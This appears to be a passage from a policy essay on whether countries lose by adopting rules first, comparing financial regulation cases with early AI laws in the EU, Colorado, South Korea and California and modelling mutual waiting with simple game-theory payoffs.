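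Several other financial centres, including Hong Kong, Singapore and Switzerland, tax share trading unilaterally. Matheson takes this as evidence that such taxes don't automatically drive out an unacceptable amount of business. Established centres may also lose less than newer ones, because traders like to be where other traders are. A country can therefore tax share trading unilaterally, but Sweden's experience shows that it shouldn't tax the part of a transaction that people can most easily do somewhere else.

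### Did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act drive companies from New York?

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The law required companies listed on American stock exchanges to adopt stricter controls over their accounts, and parts of it applied to foreign companies too. Foreign companies could list their shares in London instead, and critics soon blamed the law for a fall in new foreign listings in New York.

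*Regulation and Bonding* (Piotroski and Srinivasan, 2008) examined foreign companies that listed in the United States or Britain between 1995 and 2006. It estimated how size, industry, home country and market conditions affected where a company listed, then checked whether that choice changed after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It found no shift away from the United States among large companies choosing between a US exchange and London's Main Market. But small companies choosing between the American exchange Nasdaq and AIM, London's market for smaller companies, became about 28% less likely to choose Nasdaq.

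Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2007), in *Has New York Become Less Competitive in Global Markets?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the law. New foreign listings fell on London's Main Market as well as in New York, and changes in the kinds of companies seeking a listing explained the fall. The result depends somewhat on the comparison period. When they based their forecast on 1997–2001 instead of 1990–2001, New York had fewer listings than expected in 2004 and 2005. But London's shortfall was larger, which makes it hard to blame an American law.

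The two studies agree about large companies and differ mainly over AIM. Doidge and colleagues argue that the typical company there was too small to have listed in New York, so AIM's growth did not take listings from New York. Piotroski and Srinivasan partly avoid this objection by counting only the 159 of 303 AIM companies that met Nasdaq's requirements. A company that qualified for Nasdaq might never have considered listing there, so the 28% figure is less certain than it looks. But it is plausible that the law put off small companies most, because they have less revenue to pay for extra accounting controls.

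A strict law can also attract companies. Doidge and colleagues found that foreign companies listed in New York were worth more than similar companies not listed there, and that this advantage lasted through 2005. A London listing brought no such gain. They attribute the New York advantage to American law, which reassures other investors by limiting what a controlling shareholder can take from the company.

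Piotroski and Srinivasan found evidence of both effects. After the law, companies worth about $36.5 billion in total listed in London even though their characteristics suggested they would choose the United States. Others worth about $24.6 billion, nearly all from emerging economies, did the opposite. The United States seems to have lost small listings by moving first, and partly made up for the loss by attracting companies that wanted strict rules. A smaller country with the same law might gain less, since an American listing also gives companies access to a huge capital market.

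### Countries agreed on bank rules, then waited to apply them

Sweden and the United States acted first and lost business as a result. Several governments agreed on bank capital rules together but still hesitated to be the first to implement them.

Capital rules require a bank to raise part of its funding from shareholders, who bear losses before depositors do. In the 2008 financial crisis, many banks had too little capital to absorb their trading losses. The Basel Committee, in which regulators from the main financial centres agree on common standards, therefore wrote stricter rules in a package called Basel III. It finished the rules on trading risk in January 2019. Members agreed to apply them from January 2022, then moved the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013*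 (2026). But each member had to put the rules into its own law.

| Date | What happened | Whose progress it cited |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The EU postponed its trading-risk rules from January 2025 to January 2026 | Mainly the United States |
| September 2024 | Britain postponed the final Basel package by six months, to January 2026 | Other countries in general |
| January 2025 | Britain postponed the package again, to January 2027 | The United States |
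| June 2025 | The EU postponed its trading-risk rules again, to January 2027 | Other countries in general |
| March 2026 | The United States published a new proposal without a start date | Not applicable |
| June 2026 | The EU adopted measures to offset the effect of its rules until the end of 2029 | Mainly the United States, but also Britain |

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, made Britain's decisions. In January 2025 it said it wanted more clarity about American plans, and also mentioned competitiveness and growth. Britain later postponed until 2028 the part of the trading-risk rules that covers banks calculating risk with their own models. By June 2026 the European Commission was listing Britain's dates among its reasons for easing the EU's rules, although Britain had delayed because of the United States.

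The American proposal of March 2026 did not settle the matter, because it departed from the Basel standards and the consultation on it was due to run until mid-June. The EU's measures of 4 June were not yet final either. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* explains that the European Parliament and the member states had three months to object and could extend that period to six.

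Canada and Japan had applied the trading-risk rules by mid-2024 without waiting, and the EU applied the rest of Basel III in January 2025.

Burnham hopes that a G20 agreement on AI will clear the way for national laws. The Basel members had already gone further, with detailed rules and a common start date. An AI agreement without either would give governments even more room to wait for each other.

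### A limit on delay, and a way around it

EU law allowed the Commission to postpone the trading-risk rules by at most two years if other countries fell behind. The June 2025 postponement used up the second year, so the rules had to start in January 2027. But the law also allowed temporary changes for up to three years, and the Commission used them to cancel much of the rules' effect.

The main change is a multiplier for any bank whose capital requirement would otherwise rise. Suppose a bank needs €1 billion of capital for its trading under the old rules and €1.25 billion under the new ones. A multiplier of 0.8 brings the requirement back to €1 billion. The bank has to calculate its risks in the new way but doesn't have to hold more capital. So the limit on delay ensured that the rules would start on time, but not that they would make banks safer straight away.

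Waiting also made the rules more expensive for countries that wanted to apply them. A bank that uses its own models needs evidence of real market prices and must hold more capital where prices are scarce. Specialist companies could collect this data and sell it to many banks. The Commission found that few such services had developed, partly because major countries had delayed the rules and few banks were using the new models. An early adopter's banks therefore need more capital than they would if other countries had acted too, and the burden of this extra capital is part of P.

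A similar problem could arise with AI model testing. If only one country requires outside testing, few companies may specialise in it, and the first developers to need a test may pay a high price. But a developer could use the same test for many customers, so the cost may be small compared with its sales.

The delays also affected how much information supervisors received. The EU had required banks to report under the trading-risk rules before making them binding, so supervisors could see how banks were preparing. But when Britain delayed its package in January 2025, it paused a data collection meant to help set each bank's requirements.

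### Should a mid-sized financial centre follow?

Britain had a reasonable case for the delay. Banks compete across borders for large trading clients, and a bank can often handle the same trade in London or New York. If Britain had acted in 2026 and the United States had then chosen lighter rules, London could have lost business. Some of it might not have come back, judging by how much trading in Swedish shares stayed abroad in 1992. Banks might also have had to change their systems twice, once for the British rules and again if Britain later moved closer to the American version.

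Britain also limited its delay by setting a new start date and keeping 1 January 2030 as the date for full implementation, which shortened the transition for banks. A year's delay on those terms is much easier to defend than waiting to see what the United States eventually does.

Capital rules protect the country that adopts them. If a British bank has more capital, it is less likely to need rescuing by British taxpayers, whatever American banks do. Sweden's tax lost its revenue when trading left, but capital rules still have some benefit when business moves abroad. If a risky trade moves from a British bank to an American one, Britain loses the business but also some of the risk. Some risk remains because a failing American bank can still hurt the British banks that deal with it.

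This reply doesn't show that Britain was wrong to wait, because Britain could gain from the extra protection and still lose more if enough business left. But the Prudential Regulation Authority's announcement didn't estimate the gain or the loss, so it doesn't show that waiting was worth it.

In January 2025, the EU postponed only the rules on trading risk, where banks compete most directly with foreign rivals, and applied the rest. This was better targeted than Britain's decision to postpone the whole package. A bank can move its dealings with an international fund to New York, but not a branch that lends to families in Leeds, so fear of losing business to other countries was a weak reason to delay the rules for ordinary lending.

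### Which parts of AI can move?

For AI rules, too, it matters whether a company can avoid the rule and keep its customers. Like Swedish share trading, model training can move abroad. If Britain required a licence to train models on its territory, a developer could train in another country and still sell the finished model in Britain. Moving would take longer than calling a different broker, since a developer needs staff, electricity and data centres. But the developer could start its next training run elsewhere without moving its existing operations.

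Selling a model to local organisations is more like registering a British share. A rule that applies to every model sold in Britain, wherever the developer trained it, removes the advantage of moving training abroad. It works best where the customer or developer needs something from the state, such as approval for a medical device or a public contract. It works badly for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer may not need British customers, payments or permission.

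| What the AI rule covers | Closest case in finance | Likely response to a rule in one country |
|---|---|---|
| Training within the country | Sweden's tax on brokers | Developers train elsewhere and keep their customers |
| Some models but not close substitutes | Sweden's tax on bonds | Users switch to models the rule doesn't cover |
| Where a young company sets up or raises money | Sarbanes-Oxley | Small companies are the most likely to go elsewhere |
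| Models sold to local organisations | British stamp duty | Developers comply or lose the sales |
| Use by local banks, hospitals and employers | Capital rules for local lending | The activity mostly stays |

Reynolds's fear that developers would withhold models from Britain doesn't fit the Swedish case well. The foreigners who left Stockholm's brokers lost little, because they kept trading the same shares in London. A developer that left Britain would lose its customers there, but those customers would also lose the product.

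The AI Security Institute's early access to models is closer to the Swedish case, because a developer can end it as easily as a foreign investor could stop using a Swedish broker. A duty to submit models for testing should therefore apply to every model sold in Britain, wherever the developer is based, though the institute could still lose its early access as a result.

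## What happened to the first movers on AI

The European Union, Colorado, South Korea and California all adopted AI laws before most comparable jurisdictions. Their experience covers less than three years, but it is more directly relevant to AI than the examples of Swedish share trading and European chemicals. All four made concessions, only some of which were related to acting alone.

### The EU delayed its rules on uses but not on models

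The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It also regulates high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses borrowers. The maker of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works, allow people to oversee it, and check that it complies with the law before selling it.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must document each model and summarise its training data. For the most capable models, they must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents.

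The EU amended the act in July 2026. Cooley lists the old and new dates:

| Part of the act | Original start | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged, with two more bans from December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | August 2026 | Unchanged |
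| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new bans cover AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament added them during the negotiations, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Legislators also rejected the Commission's plan to let companies stop registering systems they judge not to be high-risk. So the final law was stricter in some ways than the Commission had proposed.

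The delay will have effects after December 2027, because the act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start. If a company sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The extra 16 months give companies more time to release exempt products. But many AI products change often, so some of these exemptions may not last long.

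### Late standards explain most of the delay

The opening paragraphs of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to problems with Europe's own preparations, namely late technical standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. A technical standard turns a general duty, such as making a system accurate enough, into something a company can test. The European standards bodies were supposed to finish the standards in April 2025 but missed the date. Without them, a company could test a hiring tool thoroughly and still not know whether it had met the law.

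The Commission's original proposal fits this explanation. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that duties on uses such as hiring would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, and duties on regulated products 12 months after. The Commission also set latest possible dates, which became the fixed dates in the final law. This formula did not depend on what the United States or China did, whereas the EU openly cited American delays when it postponed its rules on banks' trading risk.

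The EU also kept to its schedule for the duties on general-purpose models, whose leading developers are mostly American, while delaying duties that fall on many European companies. If American pressure had been the main reason for the amendment, the duties on general-purpose models would have been the obvious ones to postpone.

Foreign competition still played some part. Niestadt traces the wider package to the Commission's wish to make Europe more competitive and to Draghi's warning that heavy regulation can hold European companies back "compared to other blocs". Industry groups lobbied for more time. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the same dates the EU chose. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to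 2027* that some experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the EU's retreat from rules only a year old.

The amendment also made changes that missing standards don't explain. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support their learning. The Commission had proposed removing this duty from companies, which it expected to save businesses about €223 million a year. It estimated that delaying the high-risk duties would save €68 million to €204 million, or at most about 45 cents per EU resident. This estimate covers only administrative costs, but it gives little support to the idea that the high-risk duties would have been a heavy burden on European companies competing with American ones. The Commission did not publish a separate impact assessment, so it is hard to judge whether a shorter delay would have been enough.

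Most of the cost of late standards is part of C, not the first-mover penalty, because somebody would have to write the standards even if all countries passed the law on the same day. A follower can save time by using Europe's standards once they exist. But Europe would have gained by waiting only if another country had written standards in the meantime, and a country that was also waiting would have had no reason to write them.

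The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for high-risk uses. Companies had therefore spent most of the year preparing for duties that might not start. A late postponement is unfair to companies that prepared on time, because they have already paid for work their competitors can now put off.

### Which AI products came late to Europe?

Developers have delayed or withheld several AI products in Europe, but the best-known cases mostly involve other laws.

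| Product | What happened in the EU | Law or reason involved |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after its American and British launch | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | Meta postponed it in June 2024 and launched a limited version in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived about five months after its American launch in October 2024 | Competition law for large platforms |
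| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Since September 2024 their licence has excluded people and companies based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation, in Meta's words |

The Bard case shows that enforcement can matter more than the text of a law. Britain's data protection law is almost the same as the EU's, yet Google launched Bard in Britain on the same day as in the United States. It postponed the EU launch after Ireland's regulator complained that Google had given it too little information about Bard's effect on privacy.

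Apple said the EU's competition rules might force it to weaken its products' security. It was also in a dispute with the Commission over those rules, so the delay may have been partly a bargaining move.

Meta's decision on Llama is the closest of the four to what Reynolds fears for Britain, because Meta withheld a model from a whole region. But Meta gives Llama away, so it lost little revenue by excluding Europeans. Developers that sell subscriptions would lose more. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers meet their duties on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft agreed to sign it, but Meta refused.

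Italy enforced a rule against a leading developer on its own. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information and adding an age check. Italy has nearly 60 million people, slightly fewer than Britain. However, the changes Italy asked for were easy to make, so the case is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a demand for months of testing.

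The EU has done less well on early access to AI models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing to the AI Security Institute in Britain, a country with no AI statute at the time, but not to the EU's AI Office. This partly supports the fear that legislation puts such access at risk. But the British institute had been testing models since 2023, and Anthropic may have chosen it for its experience.

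### Colorado repealed its act before it took effect

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The act required developers and users of high-risk systems to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said it would create a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). He set up a group to propose changes and said he would prefer a national law to a patchwork of state ones. In August 2025 legislators postponed the act's start from February 2026 to the end of June.

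Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI discrimination law on 9 April 2026, and the federal government joined the case two weeks later. The government argued that the law would make developers discriminate by race, sex and religion, which would violate the US Constitution (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, 2026). The Justice Department (2026) objected in particular to an exemption for algorithms designed to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

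The federal government's intervention in the case against Colorado's AI law was apparently its first attempt to overturn a state AI law since President Trump's December 2025 executive order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The order set out a process for discouraging, challenging and possibly overriding such laws. Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement while the court considered xAI's request to block the law.

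On 14 May Polis signed a narrower replacement, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Suppose a company in Denver uses software to rank job applicants. Under the 2024 act it would have needed a programme to manage the software's risks and a regular assessment of its effects. Under the replacement it must do four things for applicants:

- Tell them that it uses the software.
- Explain a rejection within 30 days.
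- Let rejected applicants correct wrong data about themselves.
- Offer them a review by a person, as far as is commercially reasonable.

A rejected applicant can therefore still challenge the decision, but the new law no longer requires the company to check whether its software rejects some groups, such as older applicants, more often than it should. Individual complaints are unlikely to reveal such a pattern because each applicant sees only one decision.

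Federal pressure came too late to be the main reason for the change. The governor had asked for a simpler law two years earlier, companies had lobbied against the act throughout, and legislators had already postponed it once. Both houses passed the replacement by overwhelming majorities. The lawsuit probably made legislators more eager to finish before the act took effect in June. Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the revision to industry criticism and the lawsuit and does not mention companies leaving the state.

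A country that regulates AI doesn't face the same legal risk as Colorado. An American court can strike down a state's law but not a British or Australian one, so the US government would have to use tariffs or other pressure against those countries.

Colorado's 2024 act had little success as a model. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

### South Korea put its law into force but suspended the fines

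South Korea's parliament approved the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act resembles the EU's in some ways. It places extra duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending, and requires companies to label AI-generated content. It also sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, though its threshold is ten times the EU's. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea.

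South Korea wrote its AI law after the EU did but applied it sooner, since the EU's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. To help companies adjust, South Korea's government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Even after that, the largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

South Korea's grace period is a different concession from the EU's because South Korean companies already have legal duties. Officials can find out which of those duties are hard to meet, although without fines they can't be sure that companies are complying. The EU will learn less while it waits, because European companies have no high-risk duties yet.

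Moving early on AI rules has probably done South Korea little harm so far, because its law costs foreign developers little. The maximum fine is $20,000, while a company with $10 billion in annual revenue risks a fine of up to $300 million under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. A developer is unlikely to give up a market of 50 million people to avoid a fine that small, although it might leave if the law's requirements became expensive to meet.

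The United States has pressed South Korea about its technology rules, but mainly about those that don't concern AI. In a joint statement in November 2025, the two governments promised not to discriminate against American companies in digital services, including in rules on online platforms and network fees.

### California passed a lighter law, and New York moved towards it

California made its main concessions before it had a frontier AI law. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest models and made developers liable for some disasters. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Fines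 can reach $1 million per violation.

The law took effect in January 2026. Compliance was fairly cheap because the leading developers already published their own safety frameworks. Many had promised to do so at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

New York is the clearest case of one jurisdiction aligning its AI law with another's. Its legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite much of it to match California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, 72 hours, but cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

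New York's alignment saved developers the cost of meeting two different laws but weakened the stricter bill. Bradford's account of the Brussels effect, in which the strictest rule spreads, would suggest the opposite result. But her account concerns what companies do with their products, and legislators who copy a law for convenience may just as easily copy a lighter one.

Trump's order against state AI laws did not stop New York, where Hochul signed the bill days later. Federal action could still affect both states. The White House has proposed that Congress override state AI laws, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The proposal had not become law by July.

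### Has the United States now acted?

Several governments have been waiting for the United States, and on 29 September 2026 the White House announced an agreement with six companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

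1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

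The White House's accord with the AI industry creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The vice-president also praised working with companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). In the EU, the same companies face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026). The United States is not yet a first mover at the national level because it has no binding rule of its own.

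Whether the accord should satisfy a waiting government depends on why it is waiting. Britain reportedly delayed its bill in 2025 to align with Washington. It could now claim to be aligned without passing any law, because it too relies on voluntary cooperation. Solomon, the Canadian minister, complained that neither the United States nor China wanted constraints. The accord gives him little reason to change his mind, since it binds nobody and includes no Chinese company. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the time he announced the accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

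The accord is more useful to a government that fears being the only one to require outside checks. Suppose an audit costs a developer $20 million, and sharing the report with another regulator costs $100,000. (Both figures are invented.) Before the accord, a country requiring an audit might have had to impose the full $20 million cost alone. If the companies keep their promise, the country could ask for a copy of the existing report, and the developer would have little reason to leave over $100,000. The country might still need a law to get the report. The accord does not clearly require companies to publish the results, and they will largely choose their own auditors, as Sizov (2026) noted in a Ukrainian article.

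The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Other countries could not align with the framework while it was unpublished.

A government that was really waiting for binding American rules on frontier AI could have acted in January 2026, when a law took effect in California, where most of the companies that signed the accord have their headquarters. Congress might override that law, which is a reason to watch Congress, but that risk doesn't make a voluntary accord a substitute for binding rules.

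### How far have other countries copied the EU?

Siegmann and Anderljung forecast in 2022 that the AI Act would influence companies and governments abroad. By December 2026, the evidence about governments was clearer than the evidence about companies.

| Forecast | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smaller trading partners would copy parts of the act | Partly right, in South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan |
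| The US federal government was unlikely to copy it | Right |
| China was more likely to copy it than the US government | Unclear, since China has separate rules for different AI services |
| California might copy it | Partly right, for the duties on frontier developers |
| Companies would apply some rules on general-purpose models worldwide | Plausible, but hard to separate from what they already did |
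| Companies might do the same with hiring systems | Too early, because the duties have not started |

Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed AI laws in late 2025 that sort systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does, and Brazil's unfinished bill does the same. This similarity is only weak evidence of the EU's market power, because legislators who want to regulate AI need a model to work from, and the EU had published the most complete one. Italy's 2025 law is even weaker evidence, because Italy is an EU member and has to apply the AI Act anyway. Japan's 2025 law takes a different approach, promoting AI and setting no fines.

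California's law and the EU's duties on frontier developers both involve safety frameworks and incident reports, so a developer can write one framework for both. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before either set of duties applied, so regulators may have copied the companies as much as they influenced them.

The American approach has also spread, at least on paper. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that the American delegation rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February 2026. MeriTalk reported that the summit's declaration stressed voluntary, industry-led measures, in line with American views. All the G20 members later endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding, US-backed text that favours sector-specific rules and discourages new regulatory agencies.

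Such texts don't seem to constrain governments much. Australia and the EU both belong to the G20, yet Australia announced a new AI regulator in November 2026 and the EU's AI Office has continued to gain powers.

### Penalties from markets and from other governments

| First mover | Losses from markets | Pressure from other governments |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Late or missing products, mostly because of privacy and competition law | American tariff demands aimed at its digital rules |
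| Colorado | None known | The federal government joined a lawsuit against the act |
| South Korea | None known, with fines suspended | American demands, mainly about other digital rules |
| California | None known | A federal threat to override state laws |

The clearest penalties for adopting AI laws have all come from the US government. Companies have mostly lobbied and sued while continuing to sell their products. How markets would respond to the most expensive duties is still untested, because California dropped outside audits, South Korea set low fines, Colorado repealed its act before it took effect, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties. If those duties drive products out of Europe, the losses will probably appear around December 2027.

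Waiting for more countries to adopt a rule can help a government against penalties from developers, but it won't necessarily make Washington less hostile. A group of countries can resist tariffs better than one country can, but only if its members agree to support each other when Washington threatens one of them.

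## When mutual waiting is a coordination failure

Burnham wants the G20 to agree on AI safeguards before Britain legislates. This makes sense if each country would gain from a rule that the others also adopted, but would lose by adopting it alone. Mutual waiting is then a coordination failure. It is stable, meaning that no country gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs, but all the countries prefer another stable outcome that they could reach together.

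Countries may also have reasons to wait for each other that a promise to act together would not remove. Whether they do depends on how a country fares if it moves alone and how it fares if it waits while another moves alone.

### Four situations that look alike

Suppose two similar countries are each deciding whether to require outside testing of AI models. Using invented figures, say each country gains 4 if both adopt the rule and 0 if neither does.

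Suppose also that developers release their models late in a country that is alone in requiring tests, so that country loses 2. The other country gains 1 by waiting, because it can read the published test results. A government that expects the other to adopt the rule will adopt it too, since 4 is better than 1. If it expects the other to wait, it will also wait, since 0 is better than −2. Adopting together and waiting together are both stable outcomes, but both countries prefer adopting together. This is an assurance game, and mutual waiting is a coordination failure only in this case. The political scientist Oye (1985) uses an older name, Stag Hunt, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. The name refers to hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

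If a government thinks the other government will adopt the rule with probability p, adopting it is worth 4p − 2(1 − p) on average, and waiting is worth p. The two are equal when p is 40%, so a government does better by adopting the rule if it thinks the chance is higher than that. Two governments that each put the chance at 30% will both wait, and each may take the other's delay as proof that it was right to wait.

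Now suppose that the country that waits attracts investment from the one that moves, so waiting while the other moves is worth 5 instead of 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by waiting whatever the other does, because 5 is better than 4 and 0 is better than −2. Even a government that is certain the other will act prefers to wait, so the countries need an agreement that leaves a country worse off for breaking it.

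A country that acts alone may also benefit. Suppose testing protects its residents enough to give it a gain of 1, while the other country gets the safer models without acting and gains 5. Each government would rather act than have no rule anywhere, but hopes the other will go first. Game theorists call this Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains that the best choice is the opposite of what the other side is likely to do. With these numbers, a government should wait if it thinks the chance that the other will act is above 50%. Reassurance that others will act therefore makes countries less likely to act in Chicken, but more likely to act in an assurance game. The earlier example of countries learning from each other's rules had the same problem.

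If moving alone gains 1 and waiting yields only 1, each country should adopt the rule at once. Oye calls this Harmony. Governments that wait in this case have misjudged the payoffs or have some other reason to wait.

| Lone mover's payoff | Payoff from waiting while the other moves | Game | Stable outcomes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | Assurance game | Both adopt, or neither does | Adopt if the other will with a chance of at least 40% |
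| −2 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Neither adopts | Wait, unless an agreement is enforceable |
| 1 | 5 | Chicken | One adopts and the other waits | Adopt unless the other probably will |
| 1 | 1 | Harmony | Both adopt | Adopt at once |

A country should move alone if its payoff from doing so is above 0, and it should follow another country if its payoff from waiting would be below 4.

Real countries have different interests, and one that profits from staying out of a common rule can stop the others from adopting it. *Regulatory Competition and International Cooperation* (Genschel and Plümper, 1997) describes a case from 1989, when the European Commission proposed a common 15% tax on interest. Germany had introduced its own tax that January but decided in April to abolish it, after investors moved money abroad. It tried again in 1993 with a rate of 30%, and collected 11 billion marks instead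 of the expected 24 billion. Much of the money that left Germany went to Luxembourg, which had no such tax and opposed the common one. A German promise to keep taxing interest would not have persuaded Luxembourg to join, because the German tax brought it business.

### A strong Brussels effect can remove the reason to wait

In the assurance game, the rule's benefit minus its ordinary cost, B − C, might be 4 whether or not the other country acts. A country that moves alone also incurs a first-mover penalty, P, of 6, so its payoff is 4 − 6 = −2. If the Brussels effect leads enough foreign companies to follow the rule, the penalty might fall to 3. The lone mover's payoff would then be 4 − 3 = 1, and the game would become Harmony.

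This effect needs to hold for only one of the two countries. If a large market gains by moving alone, it will adopt the rule without any promise from the small one. The small country will then follow, because a payoff of 4 is better than 1. If they waited for an agreement instead, each would lose 4 for every year of delay.

But the Brussels effect can also make waiting more attractive, because people in the small country get the safer models even if it passes no law. If that raises the small country's payoff from waiting from 1 to 5, it would never copy the rule. The large country should still adopt the rule, unless it expects another large market to do so first.

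A country's incentive to adopt a rule can also depend on how many others have adopted it. Genschel and Plümper found that the 1988 Basel accord on bank capital became more attractive as more countries joined, because credit rating agencies began to judge banks by it. Governments outside the original group adopted it to help their banks prove they were sound. Taxing interest was likely to become less attractive as more countries did it, since a tax haven earns more when it has fewer competitors.

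A limit on training AI models resembles the interest tax, because the last country without such a limit could attract developers from all the others. Outside testing could become more like the bank standard if hospitals and insurers abroad started asking for test results. A developer would then want its models tested even where the law did not require it.

### Why nobody starts when everyone would follow

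If two governments in the assurance game knew each other's payoffs, one could go first and count on the other to follow. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, studies the same problem among companies choosing a technical standard. It shows that companies with identical preferences will all switch to a better one if each knows what the others want.

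Companies can get stuck on an old standard when they don't know whether others want to switch. A company may like the new standard enough to follow others but not enough to risk being the only one to switch. If every company is in this position, nobody starts, although all would gain from switching together. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. Similarly, Britain and Canada might each be willing to follow the other on AI testing, but both wait because each mistakes the other's caution for opposition.

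The risk of going first is smaller if the loss is temporary. Suppose a country that moves alone loses 2 in the first year. If the other country then follows, the first mover gains 4 in each of the next two years. Otherwise, the first mover repeals the rule and loses nothing more. Going first is worthwhile if the other country is more than 25% likely to follow, because a one-in-four chance of gaining 8 is worth 2. If the rule would last only one year after the first, the chance would have to be above 50%.

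This assumes that a repeal brings back whatever the country lost. A delayed AI model will arrive eventually, but a company that has built its offices elsewhere may not return. The first mover also bears more of the transition costs. Farrell and Saloner (1986) found in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that early adopters of a new standard bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of being incompatible with everyone else. A government might therefore hesitate even if it were fairly sure that others would follow.

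One objection is that people usually solve coordination problems. Spulber, in *Unlocking Technology*, argues that consumers can coordinate and that economies rarely get stuck with an inferior technology. Governments should find coordination even easier, since there are few of them and they meet regularly. If they have discussed AI rules for years without adopting any, perhaps some do not want the rules. That is a fair reason to doubt that a long delay is a coordination failure. But a company that solves a compatibility problem can often profit by selling the solution, whereas a minister who persuades other countries to regulate AI gets little reward.

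### Disputes over whose standard prevails

Governments may all want a common rule and still delay because each wants the others to adopt its version. They are then bargaining over whose version to use, and being surer that the others want a rule would not settle the dispute.

Suppose a common rule would last ten years. Under Britain's version, Britain gains 5 a year and Canada gains 3. Under Canada's version, the gains are reversed. If Britain gives in now, it gets 30. If it holds out for a year, it gets nine years at 5, or 45, if it wins, and 27 if it then gives in. Holding out is worthwhile if Britain thinks it has more than a one-in-six chance of winning. Canada can make the same calculation, so both may refuse, and together they lose 8 in the first year.

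A rule that lasts longer gives each side more reason to hold out. If the rule would last only three years, Britain would need more than a 75% chance of winning to justify holding out. Governments may therefore argue longer over the terms of a permanent AI treaty than over those of a trial agreement.

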